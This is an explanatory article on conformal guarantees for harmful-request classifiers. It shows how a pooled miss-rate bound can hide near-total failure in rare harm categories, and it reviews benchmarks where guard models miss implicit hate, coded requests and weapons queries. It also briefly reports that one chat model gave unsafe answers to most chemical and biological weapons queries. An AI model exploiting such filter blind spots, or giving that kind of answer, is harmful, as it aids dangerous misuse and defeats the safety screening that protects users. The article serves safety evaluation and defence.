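# Conformal guarantees by harm category for harmful-request classifiers

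## What does a conformal guarantee promise about a harmful-request classifier?

A harmful-request classifier is a model that scores how harmful each prompt looks before an AI system receives it, and blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. Developers also call it a guard model or a guardrail. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding how often a model errs, introduced by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others in the late 1990s. It needs only a trained model of any kind and some labelled examples that weren't used in training. It uses these to build a rule whose error rate stays, on average, below a level the user picks in advance.

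With both, an operator can state that its filter lets through at most 5% of harmful requests on average. The proof is short, but readers can easily take the statement to mean more than the proof supports, mainly because "on average" can refer to quite different populations of requests.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The two main kinds of harmful-request classifier are small models trained for this one task, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and general-purpose language models, such as GPT or Claude, instructed to report whether a request is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 screening systems of both kinds from 17 developers and found that the best of each kind detected 93–96% of plainly harmful content.

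Many of these models output a word rather than a number. Llama Guard, for example, begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe". The usual way to get a score, which *TWGuard* (2026) describes in a study of guardrails for local languages, is to use the probability that the model assigned to that first word. This gives each prompt x a score s(x), which is higher for prompts that look more harmful.

The classifier blocks a request x if its score s(x) is at least a threshold t, and allows it otherwise. A miss is a harmful request that is allowed, and the miss rate is the probability that a harmful request scores below t. A false block is a harmless request that is blocked, and the false-block rate is the probability that a harmless request scores at least t. Lowering t reduces misses but increases false blocks, and raising t does the opposite.

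Developers mostly choose t by trying values on a sample of labelled prompts. For example, the classifier for Bangla prompts in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a request at an unsafe score of 0.43. Its developers picked that value on 348 labelled examples to balance harmful prompts caught against harmless ones refused, and they keep a second setting, 0.35, for operators who want to catch more. This method is sensible, but it doesn't bound the error rate on new requests, which can be well above the target. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tuned a threshold on phishing scores from Claude Sonnet 4, aiming to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails. On new emails from the same collection, the threshold flagged 4% of the legitimate ones.

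"Harmful" also covers a great many different things, and policies divide it into categories. One current list comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, maintains. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set it out, the list has twelve hazard categories in three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
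- nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy;
- contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others: specialized advice (electoral, financial, medical or legal) and sexual content.

The AILuminate standard puts fraud under nonviolent crimes, with theft, drug offences and hacking. Waibl and colleagues divide the same range of harms into eleven categories and give cyber offences a separate one. The categories are therefore a policy choice, and an operator who cares about fraud in particular may need a finer list than either. The AILuminate standard also applies to a model's responses, not to prompts, so using it to sort requests is an adaptation, though a reasonable one. A single response can violate several of its categories at once.

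### From scores to prediction sets

The most widely used form of the method is split conformal prediction, which Vovk calls inductive. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for a classifier that outputs a probability for each label:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data, then freeze it.
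2. Hold back a calibration set: n labelled examples that the classifier never saw in training.
3. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
4. Choose an error level α, sort the n nonconformity scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that is, (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. Call it q.
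5. For a new example, try each possible label in turn and keep every label whose nonconformity score is at most q. The labels that remain form the prediction set.

The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Coverage is at least 1 − α. When no two scores tie it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the method does not buy its safety by being wildly cautious about coverage. (It can still be cautious about set size, which is a different matter.)

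Suppose the only labels are harmful and harmless, and s(x) is the classifier's probability that request x is harmful. The prediction set includes harmful if 1 − s(x) ≤ q and harmless if s(x) ≤ q. If q is 0.7, a request scoring 0.9 gets {harmful}, one scoring 0.1 gets {harmless}, and anything from 0.3 to 0.7 gets both labels. If the classifier is sharper and q is 0.2, requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.8 get neither label, because a middling score would be unusual for either a harmful or a harmless prompt. For a given q, the filter can produce two-label sets or empty sets, but not both.

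An operator can attach an action to each outcome:

| Prediction set | Natural action | Does it count as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| {harmful} | Block | Only if the request is harmless |
| {harmless} | Allow | Only if the request is harmful |
| {harmful, harmless} | Send to a human reviewer | Never |
| Empty | Send to a reviewer, or use the likelier label | Always |

In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues treat the last two rows as refusals to decide, either because the case is ambiguous (two labels) or because it resembles nothing familiar (an empty set). The scheme in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which sorts cases into violations and non-violations, avoids empty sets by adding the more likely label whenever both labels fail the test. It proceeds when the set has one label and sends two-label cases for review.

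A two-label set always contains the true label, so it lowers the overall error rate without deciding whether to block or allow the request. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among single-label sets, which lead to a block or an allow without review, is (α − P(empty)) / P(single label). If α is 5%, no request gets an empty set, and 40% of requests get a single label, the error rate among the decided requests is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. The formula is exact for a version of the method that receives each true label before the next prediction, and approximate for split conformal prediction with a large calibration set. In both cases, an operator would be wrong to read "95% coverage" as "95% of our automatic decisions are right". Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers also got the error rate for single-label sets wrong.

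### A threshold that bounds misses

A chat service that has to answer within seconds can hardly pass its ambiguous prompts to a person. If block and allow are the only actions, a simpler one-sided rule will do, and it bounds directly the error that a safety filter exists to prevent. The calibration set now consists of n harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The operator computes the score of each, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and calculates

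k = ⌊α(n+1)⌋,

which is α(n+1) rounded down. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. The filter blocks every request that scores at or above it. Here α is the target, the highest miss rate the operator will accept. The claim is that the filter misses a new harmful request with probability at most α.

The rule is the one-label case of a construction that Vovk (2018) uses in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* to control errors separately for each label. The filter blocks a request whenever the prediction set contains the label "harmful", even if it also contains "harmless".

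The proof only requires counting ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new harmful request. A miss happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is strictly below the k-th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this is the same as Sₙ₊₁ being among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. If the new request is the same kind of prompt as the calibration requests, so that only chance determined which of the n + 1 arrived last, its score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability of a miss is therefore k/(n+1), which is at most α because k is α(n+1) rounded down.

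Ties don't weaken the bound. The filter blocks a request whose score equals the threshold, so a miss requires that at most k of the n + 1 scores, including the request's own, are less than or equal to the request's score. At most k of the n + 1 prompts can meet this condition, because the highest-scoring prompt that meets it has a score at least as high as all the others that do. Each prompt is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a miss is still at most k/(n + 1).

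With n = 999 harmful calibration prompts and a target miss rate of α = 5%, k = α(n+1) = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the threshold is the 50th lowest of the 999 scores. Without ties, exactly 49 calibration prompts score below it. The classifier misses a new harmful request with probability 50/1,000, exactly the 5% target. This probability is over the random draw of both the calibration prompts and the new request. For any one calibration set, the miss rate is a fixed number near 5% and may be above it.

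If the calibration set is too small, the guarantee can only be met by blocking every request. With 18 harmful prompts and the same target, α(n+1) is 0.95 and k rounds down to zero, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold. The threshold has to be set below every possible score, which blocks harmless requests too. With 19 prompts, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. For a 1% target, k reaches 1 at 99 prompts.

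The rule works equally well for capping false alarms. Bista and colleagues calibrate on 2,000 legitimate emails and no phishing. They convert each new email's rank into a p-value, roughly the fraction of legitimate emails that look at least as suspicious. An email with a p-value above 0.10 passes. Successively lower values send it to an analyst, then to a specialist, and at 0.005 or below the filter blocks it automatically. On average, at most 0.5% of legitimate emails are blocked. The guarantee does not cover how much phishing the filter catches, which has to be measured, just as the false-block rate does when the calibration set contains only harmful prompts. Bounding both error rates would take two calibrations and, in general, a middle range of scores where the filter does not decide.

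### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on the step about equally likely ranks, which relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new request does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) points out that the proof does not require independence. If an operator shuffles a finite log of harmful prompts, calibrates on the first 999 and tests on the next one, the draws are not independent because each removes a prompt from the pool. They are still exchangeable, so the bound holds.

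The classifier must also stay fixed. If its training data had included the calibration prompts, it would probably score them higher than new harmful prompts. The threshold would then be too high, and the filter would miss a larger share of harmful prompts than the target allows. Bista and colleagues therefore require developers to train, validate, freeze, calibrate and deploy the classifier in that order, and to use a fresh calibration set after every update.

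In *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) call the exchangeability assumption unrealistic for many language applications. Their example is text generation, where each word depends on the ones before it, so the objection does not apply to a filter that handles one request at a time. A more pressing worry for a filter is that its calibration prompts come from somewhere other than its users. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that jailbreak detector thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on curated harmless prompts mostly produced rates above 9% on prompts from real users.

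The guarantee is distribution-free, which means it holds for every distribution of requests and nobody has to model that distribution. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities either. The proof uses only their order, so if the scores lie between 0 and 1, an operator could square them all, or transform them in any other way that preserves their order, and after recalibration the filter would block the same requests.

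The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad. If a classifier assigns scores at random, calibration on harmful prompts still produces a threshold that 95% of harmful requests reach. But harmless requests get the same random scores, so 95% of them reach it too, and the filter is useless because it blocks nearly everything. A bound on the miss rate is therefore not evidence of a good classifier unless the false-block rate is reported with it.

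Bista and colleagues' experiments show a milder version of that tradeoff. Conformal calibration reduced false alarms from Claude Sonnet 4's scores from 4% to 0.8%, inside the 1% target, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, detection fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%. Much of this loss came from GPT-4o's coarse scores. It gave only ten distinct values across the whole collection, so there were few possible thresholds, and the nearest one that met the target reduced false alarms to 0.1%, far lower than required. In a separate run with some randomness in the model's answers, averaging three scores per email instead of using one raised detection from 28.5% to 73.2% at about the same rate of false alarms. A harmful-request filter with coarse scores would have the opposite problem and block too much. If many requests tie at the k-th lowest score, the filter blocks all of them,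 including the harmless ones.

### Three populations to average over

The calibration set determines which population of requests a bound of "at most 5%" applies to. A bound that holds on average over a whole population is called a marginal guarantee.

The widest population is all traffic, both harmful and harmless. The two-label recipe covers this population when its calibration set is a plain sample of requests, but the resulting guarantee is nearly useless for safety. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and a broken classifier gives every request a score of 0.1. Nearly all calibration examples are harmless and have a nonconformity score of 0.1, so q is 0.1 and every request gets the set {harmless}. Coverage is 99%, above the guaranteed 95%, even though the filter misses every harmful request.

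The one-sided rule calibrates on harmful prompts alone, so the 5% refers only to harmful requests and harmless traffic cannot dilute it. It is still an average over the mixture of harms in the calibration set, and a category with a small share of that mixture can fare far worse. The mixture also affects published detection rates. Waibl and colleagues tested on 100 prompts from each of eleven harm categories plus 300 harmless ones. Detection rates on such a set weight every harm category equally, although the categories are almost certainly not equally common in real traffic.

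The narrowest of the three populations is a single category. A category-conditional guarantee bounds the error rate within each category separately. Vovk illustrates the need for this with a predictor that errs 10% of the time for men and never for women. With equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 5%, which is wrong for both groups. Vovk proves that calibrating within each category gives the category-conditional guarantee for any set of categories fixed before calibration. The rank argument still applies, with n_k, the number of calibration prompts in category k, in place of n. With 999 fraud prompts for calibration and a threshold at their 50th lowest score, the filter misses at most 5% of fraud requests on average, however rare fraud is among harmful requests.

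The AILuminate prompt sets have 1,000 prompts for each of the twelve hazards, which would be enough to calibrate a threshold for each one. But contractors wrote these prompts on commission, imitating naive and somewhat knowledgeable users. A threshold calibrated on them would bound the miss rate for requests of that kind. Whether the bound also held for real users' fraud attempts would depend on how closely those attempts resemble the contractors' prompts.

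## How can a classifier meet its guarantee and still miss most of one category?

A miss-rate bound calibrated on harmful prompts limits the average miss rate across all kinds of harm, so it guarantees much less about any single kind. If the bound is 5%, a classifier can meet it while missing every request of a kind that makes up less than 5% of harmful requests.

### What an average allows

Write p_k for the share of category k, meaning the fraction of all harmful requests that belong to it, and m_k for its miss rate. If every harmful request belongs to exactly one of K categories, the overall miss rate M is the average of the category miss rates, weighted by share:

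M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p_K m_K.

None of these terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the sum. If M is at most α, then p_k m_k is at most α too, and dividing by the share gives

m_k ≤ α / p_k.

The overall bound implies no tighter limit for category k, because all the misses could fall in that category. The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and the derivation still works if m_k is averaged in the same way. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves the same inequality for the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls. In one of its tests, every attacked field that set an action's destination got through under a 10% overall budget.

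If the target for the overall miss rate is 5%, a classifier can meet it and still miss up to 10% of a category that makes up half of harmful requests, or up to 50% of one that makes up a tenth. The guarantee does not constrain a category whose share of harmful requests is at most the target, α, so here the classifier could miss every request in a category with a share of 5% or less.

Suppose an operator's harmful traffic consists of four categories, with these invented shares and miss rates:

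| Category | Share | Miss rate | Contribution to overall miss rate | Highest miss rate a 5% target allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 70% | 2% | 1.40 points | 7.1% |
| Hate | 20% | 4% | 0.80 points | 25% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points | 55.6% |
| Weapons | 1% | 80% | 0.80 points | 100% |
| All harmful requests | 100% | 3.45% | 3.45 points | 5% |

The overall miss rate of 3.45% is well within the target, but the filter misses 80 of every 100 weapons requests. If it missed every weapons request, the overall rate would rise only to 3.65%.

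Testing the filter on a sample of harmful prompts would probably not expose the problem unless someone broke the results down by category. An otherwise identical filter that missed 5% of weapons requests instead of 80% would have an overall miss rate of 2.70%. On 1,000 harmful prompts drawn in these proportions, the standard error of the measured miss rate is a little over half a percentage point, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two filters. Reading through the misses might not help much either, because 140 of every 345 are fraud requests and 80 are weapons requests, and a reviewer could easily conclude that fraud is the weak spot.

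Conformal calibration can make this problem worse. The rule sets the highest threshold that the target permits, so with many calibration prompts and few tied scores, it brings the overall miss rate to almost exactly 5%. The overall miss rate of the filter in the table is 1.55 points below the target, so the rule would raise the threshold, which never lowers the miss rate in any category.

Once the overall rate equals the target, any category that does worse than the target must be offset by others that do better:

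m_k − α = ((1 − p_k) / p_k) × (α − m_rest),

where m_rest is the miss rate over all the other categories together. For a 1% category the multiplier is 99. If the filter misses 4.5% of everything else, half a point better than the target, the weapons miss rate is 49.5 points worse than the target, or 54.5%. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, derive this relation for two classes and describe it as conservation of coverage. It is the weighted average rearranged, but it shows how a barely visible surplus in the common categories can pay for a very large failure in a rare one.

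In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients on average but for none under the age of 25. By the inequality above, this can happen only if the under-25s are at most 5% of patients. Barber and colleagues also use the inequality in reverse. An overall bound of αp is enough to hold a group with share p to an error rate of α, but they consider this unsatisfactory because it makes predictions far too cautious. In the weapons category, for example, the overall target would have to be 0.05%, so the operator would need 1,999 harmful calibration prompts before the rule could do anything except block every request. With exactly 1,999, the threshold would be the lowest score among them.

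The same arithmetic applies to a guarantee over all traffic. If harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, a classifier could miss all of them and still meet a 95% coverage guarantee. Weapons requests, at 1% of harmful requests, would be one request in 10,000, so the guarantee would need an error level of 0.0005% to hold their miss rate to 5%. Calibrating only on harmful prompts raises the required error level to 0.05%, which is still 100 times stricter than 5%.

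### Where the pooled threshold falls

A category's share of harmful requests determines how high its miss rate could be while the classifier still meets its guarantee, but its actual miss rate depends on its scores and on the threshold, which the common categories largely determine.

With 999 harmful calibration prompts, the shares in the table and a 5% target, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. About ten of the prompts concern weapons. If those ten have the lowest scores, the threshold is the 40th lowest of the other 989 scores. If they have the highest, it is the 50th lowest of the other 989. The weapons prompts can therefore move the threshold by only ten places in the ranking of the other prompts, which may be a tiny change in score. The weapons miss rate is the fraction of weapons requests that score below this threshold, which is set mostly by fraud and hate prompts. If the threshold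 is 0.6 and most weapons requests score around 0.3, the classifier misses most of them.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove exactly when a category's miss rate exceeds the overall target, assuming unlimited calibration data, in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, an audit of forecasts for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Applied to a filter with a 5% target, their result depends on the score that 5% of the category's harmful requests fall below. If that score is lower than the pooled threshold, the filter misses more than 5% of the category; otherwise, it misses at most 5%.

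A rare category is therefore caught as reliably as the others if its scores are as high. Even if only one request in a million were about weapons, the filter would still catch 95% of those requests, provided that at least 95% scored above the pooled threshold. Low scores cause the misses, but when a category's share is small enough, the filter can miss any number of its requests and still meet the overall guarantee. The catch rate for a category with a large share can't be as far from the target, because that category's own scores strongly affect the threshold.

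A classifier misses the requests it scores lowest, and a category's average score can hide them. Suppose nine in ten requests in a category score 0.99 and the tenth, written in coded language, scores 0.1. The average score is 0.90, which looks excellent, but a threshold of 0.6 misses 10% of the category.

A larger pooled calibration set does not help, since it only estimates the same threshold more precisely. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses language models to classify network traffic, a task close to security filtering, and reports overall coverage near its target. But coverage of certain rare attack types was as low as 48% in one dataset and 60% in another, and more calibration data did not fix this.

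One known reason a rare class scores low is that a common class resembles it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) calls this occlusion in its work on a plant-identification app, where a dominant species can overshadow a rarer one so that the model always gives the rare species a low probability. For a harmful-request filter, the look-alikes that matter are harmless requests, because the filter still blocks a weapons request it mistakes for fraud but lets through one it mistakes for chemistry homework.

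Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found a similar pattern in a model that predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The model's confident errors on the rare class were concentrated in the plainest molecules, which occur in both classes. It was confidently wrong on 9 of the 13 rare-class compounds built on a bare benzene ring, and on none of those with complex, distinctive structures. These are small counts from one split of the data. If the pattern holds for prompts, a classifier is more likely to miss harmful requests worded like everyday questions than unusual ones.

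### Why rescaling the scores does not help

The classifier might miss most of the rare category because its probabilities are inaccurate, in which case correcting them might fix the problem. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the model is overconfident, this makes its probabilities less extreme.

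When a filter has a single harm score, temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so the filter misses the same weapons requests after recalibration. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also found that rare-class coverage collapsed even though the probabilities from their candidate models were off by only 4 to 10 percentage points on average.

The effect of rescaling is less clear for models that choose among many labels, where it can change the order of scores from one example to another. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested temperature scaling on image classifiers with between 10 and 1,000 classes. With the usual nonconformity score, they saw no clear effect on the classes with the worst coverage. Coverage of those classes did improve with adaptive scores, which add up the probabilities of the true label and every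 label ranked above it. For one 100-class model, the average gap between actual and target coverage in the worst 5% of classes shrank from 12.6 to 9.0 points, but the answers became much less specific, with the average prediction set growing from 5.3 labels to 9.1.

A filter that can only block or allow requests can't use larger prediction sets to catch more weapons requests. To catch more of them without lowering the threshold for all requests, its operator has to either change how they rank against other requests, for instance by retraining the classifier, or set a separate threshold for them.

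### Measurements from other fields

The most detailed measurements of this failure come from chemistry, medicine and business records. The inequality and the condition on scores also hold for harmful requests, since neither proof depends on the subject matter. The shortfalls may be larger or smaller, though, because their size depends on how a particular model scores a particular group.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov studied virtual screening, in which a model predicts the properties of molecules to help chemists choose which ones to test in the laboratory. They used four public datasets with two classes each. For each dataset, they trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on half the compounds, calibrated it on a quarter at a 90% coverage target, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this over ten random splits. The third column of the table below shows the α/p_k bound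 calculated from their class counts.

| Prediction task | Share of the rarer class | Lowest coverage of that class consistent with 90% overall | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 78% | 89.4% |
| Passage from blood to brain | 23% | 57% | 64.8% |
| Toxic stress response | 16% | 38% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 0% | 4.2% |

In the stress-response task, measured coverage of the rare class was almost as low as a 10% overall error allowance permits, so nearly all the allowed errors were in that class. In the enzyme task, where the classes are nearly balanced, coverage of the smaller class could have dropped to 78% but stayed close to 90%.

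In the blood-to-brain results, the common class was easy for the model to classify, so that class's nonconformity scores clustered near zero and lowered the pooled cut-off. Coverage was 98.1% for the common class and 90.2% overall, so the overall figure alone would not reveal the shortfall in the rare class. Rare-class coverage was similarly low for two quite different models, at 63.3% for a neural network that takes the molecule's structure as input and 72.4% for a pretrained chemical language model. Using a separate cut-off for each class brought rare-class coverage back to about 90% for all three models.

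According to the study, its conservation relation predicts the size of the failure from quantities known before training. This claim is too strong, because the relation also requires the common class's coverage, which is measured only after training. Before training, the class shares give only the worst case, shown in the third column.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) found the same problem in a much broader comparison. It tested seven kinds of model on 15 datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and machine failures. Each model was run with its raw probabilities and with two standard corrections, and every combination was repeated with ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs in all. The rare class made up between 0.17% and 30% of each dataset. At a 90% target, coverage of the rare class averaged 30.5%. The worst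 reported case was air-pressure system failures in trucks, which made up 1.7% of the records. Gradient-boosted models, another kind of tree ensemble, covered 0.8% of those failures. Using a separate cut-off for each class raised average coverage of the rare class to 92.2%.

Singh and colleagues also tested an ordinary threshold with no conformal guarantee, chosen on the assumption that missing a rare case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It caught 80% of rare cases on average. An operator who replaced such a threshold with pooled conformal prediction would gain a guarantee but lose most of the protection against rare cases.

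The same failure occurs with more than two classes. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a skin-lesion classifier with seven classes. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target only for ordinary moles, the most common class, and fell short for the other six, including melanoma.

In these studies the rare group has its own label, so they are most like the problem of harmful requests within all traffic. Weapons requests within harmful traffic have the same label as fraud and differ only in how the model scores them, so audits of patient groups are a closer match for that problem.

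Zhong and colleagues audited forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers in two groups of research participants, of 400 and 658 people. They considered nine attributes, such as age, genetic risk and severity of symptoms, and specified the highest-risk subgroup in advance for nearly all of them. With two forecasting models and two coverage targets, this made 68 combinations. They report that coverage of the chosen subgroup was below target in 57 of these, while overall coverage was on target.

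The abstract attributes all 57 to bands calibrated on the whole population, but the paper's other figures don't fit that. Population-wide bands fell short for 44% of high-risk subgroups, and bands calibrated separately on each subgroup, often with very few patients, fell short for 71%. The 57 (84%) probably include every combination in which either method failed. The 44% is the safer figure for the kind of failure relevant to a pooled threshold.

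The audit is also the best evidence that small groups do not always have worse coverage. With a population-wide band and a 90% target, coverage was 95.1% for non-White participants (81 test visits) and 82.5% for people with the most severe symptoms (40 visits), though neither figure is precise with so few visits. The evidence from 90 larger subgroups is firmer. Coverage fell as a subgroup's own cut-off rose above the pooled one (correlation −0.83). Groups defined by genetic risk or severity averaged 6.1 points below target, while demographic groups were on target on average.

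Large groups can also fall short of the target. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had had a heart attack. At a 90% target, coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men, which implies that men were roughly half the sample. It was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over, the group at highest risk. At this target, the α/p_k bound guarantees at least 80% coverage for a group that makes up half the population, but it guarantees no minimum for a group that makes up 1%.

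Guard models also perform unevenly across categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an average F1 score under Instagram's policies of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. F1 combines detection with precision and has a maximum of 1.

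## Do the failures of these classifiers cluster in rare categories?

A filter can meet its overall target while missing most requests of a rare kind, but that possibility doesn't show that real guard models behave this way. Discussions of the problem often conflate three claims: that miss rates differ by category, that the worst categories are rare in traffic, and that rarity causes the misses. There is strong evidence that miss rates differ. There is very little on whether the worst categories are rare, because researchers mostly write their test prompts to a plan instead of sampling them from real use. The causal claim is largely conjecture, and several findings are evidence against its simplest version.

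### How far miss rates differ

*Poly-Guard*, the benchmark that found guard models much better at hate speech than at identity misrepresentation, has the most detailed results by category. Its developers started from more than 150 written policies, including Instagram's community rules, the EU AI Act and ethics guidance for American lawyers. They used GPT-4o to extract individual prohibitions, merge duplicates and group the rest into more than 400 categories. Under child sexual exploitation, for example, one rule forbids sharing abuse material even if it is fictional or AI-generated. Language models with little safety training then wrote prompts that break each rule. For the harmless examples, the developers had a model change each harmful prompt just enough to make its purpose safe. The benchmark has over 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful.

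The test covered 19 guard models and moderation services at default settings, including products from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and IBM. The table gives miss rates under Instagram's policies for four of them. Three of these, WildGuard (from the Allen Institute for AI), the 3B version of IBM's Granite Guardian and LLM Guard (a filter that runs on GPT-4o), had the lowest average miss rates of the 19. The fourth, Llama Guard 4, was the newest of Meta's models in the test.

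| Instagram category | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B | LLM Guard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and malicious code | 1.6% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 27.0% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 10.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 36.7% |
| Human trafficking | 10.2% | 12.9% | 10.2% | 55.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 12.5% | 12.3% | 10.5% | 33.4% |
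| Drugs, weapons and regulated goods | 25.3% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 59.3% |
| Identity misrepresentation | 48.4% | 39.1% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| Average of all 23 categories | 14.5% | 14.6% | 23.2% | 49.0% |

WildGuard missed at most 5% of prompts in four of the 23 categories. Granite Guardian and LLM Guard did so in one category each, and Llama Guard 4 in none. The first three also blocked many harmless prompts. Their average F1 scores and miss rates imply that WildGuard blocked roughly 39% of the harmless counterparts, Granite Guardian 53% and LLM Guard 23%. Ordinary harmless traffic would be much easier to classify, since few real users write prompts one small edit away from a violation.

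Sampling noise can't explain gaps of this size. The Instagram test has 17,064 examples for 137 rules, or about 125 per rule, and half of them are harmful. Identity misrepresentation has five rules, so about 300 harmful examples. Human trafficking, the smallest category, has three rules and about 190 harmful examples. The effective samples are smaller because many examples repeat the same text in another format, such as a post alone and then the post followed by a question to a chatbot. But a 40-point difference would be too large to attribute to noise even with far fewer examples.

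(The paper's text gives somewhat higher average F1 scores for hate speech and identity misrepresentation than its own table, where the averages over all 19 models are 0.64 and 0.24. The gap is about as wide either way.)

The results for finance and law are much less reliable. The developers wrote only five harmful and five harmless requests per rule, and some categories contain a single rule. The State Bar of Texas guidance, for example, yields eight rules in six categories. Four of those categories have five harmless requests each, so each blocked request adds 20 percentage points to the false-block rate. For the American Bar Association's guidance, the increments in the reported rates imply between 5 and 30 harmless requests per category.

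In one category drawn from California's guidance, WildGuard, LLM Guard and Granite Guardian each missed all five harmful requests. With so few requests, the true miss rate could be as low as 48% at 95% confidence. One model wrote all five from the same rule and instruction, so they probably resemble each other. The category tables have no confidence intervals, so readers have to reconstruct the counts to judge which figures to trust.

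### Services that miss whole kinds of request

A general-purpose filter can also do badly across an entire field. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 harmful medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, lethal overdoses and the medical side of chemical weapons. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 506 of them (46%) and only 2 of 1,000 harmless questions from medical exams. Three small open guard models blocked about 95% to 99% of the harmful queries, but also more of the harmless ones. How many more is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures, with ShieldGemma's false-block rate at 5.3% in one and 1.3% in the other.

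With 1,100 queries, the sampling error on the 46% is about three percentage points either way. The figure is reliable for these queries, but it doesn't show whether failures cluster in rare categories, because all ten categories are the same size and Li and colleagues report the guard models' results only in total.

They do break down results for chat models by category, and one of those results shows how an average can hide a failure. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of all queries but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons, which account for 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe answers. If weapons queries had made up 1% of the test instead of 10%, the same behavior would have produced an overall rate of about 2%. Refusals by a chat model differ from a filter's scores, but averaging can hide a failure in both.

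The two benchmarks also give very different results for some guard models. The 2B version of ShieldGemma blocked about 95% or more of the harmful medical queries but missed 97% of the harmful Instagram examples in *Poly-Guard*. Different prompts can't easily explain the whole gap, and the two teams probably set the model up differently. A category's miss rate may not hold when the model, threshold, configuration or set of prompts changes.

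*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services on hate speech against particular groups, using over five million queries run in 2024. Companies market such services mainly to websites that host users' posts and comments, though OpenAI's also filters hate speech for ChatGPT. All five missed far more hate speech when it was implicit, meaning that it used stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs. Google's Perspective API missed 20.9% of hateful texts in Civil Comments, a collection of long and mostly explicit comments, but 75.4% in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of implicit hate. Amazon's miss rate rose from 8.1% to 51.9%, and Microsoft's from 28.1% to 63.9%.

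The paper lists OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, which doesn't fit its other figures. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 70.3% and a false-block rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%. The main tables again lack intervals, but the samples are large (7,800 texts for ToxiGen and 50,000 for Civil Comments), so a typing error is a bigger worry here than chance.

### Are the weak categories rare in traffic?

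These test sets can't show whether failures cluster in rare categories, because the number of prompts in each category depends on how the researchers designed the test. Human trafficking is the smallest Instagram category in *Poly-Guard* because GPT-4o extracted three rules for it. Li and colleagues made their categories equal in size, and Hartmann and colleagues balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group.

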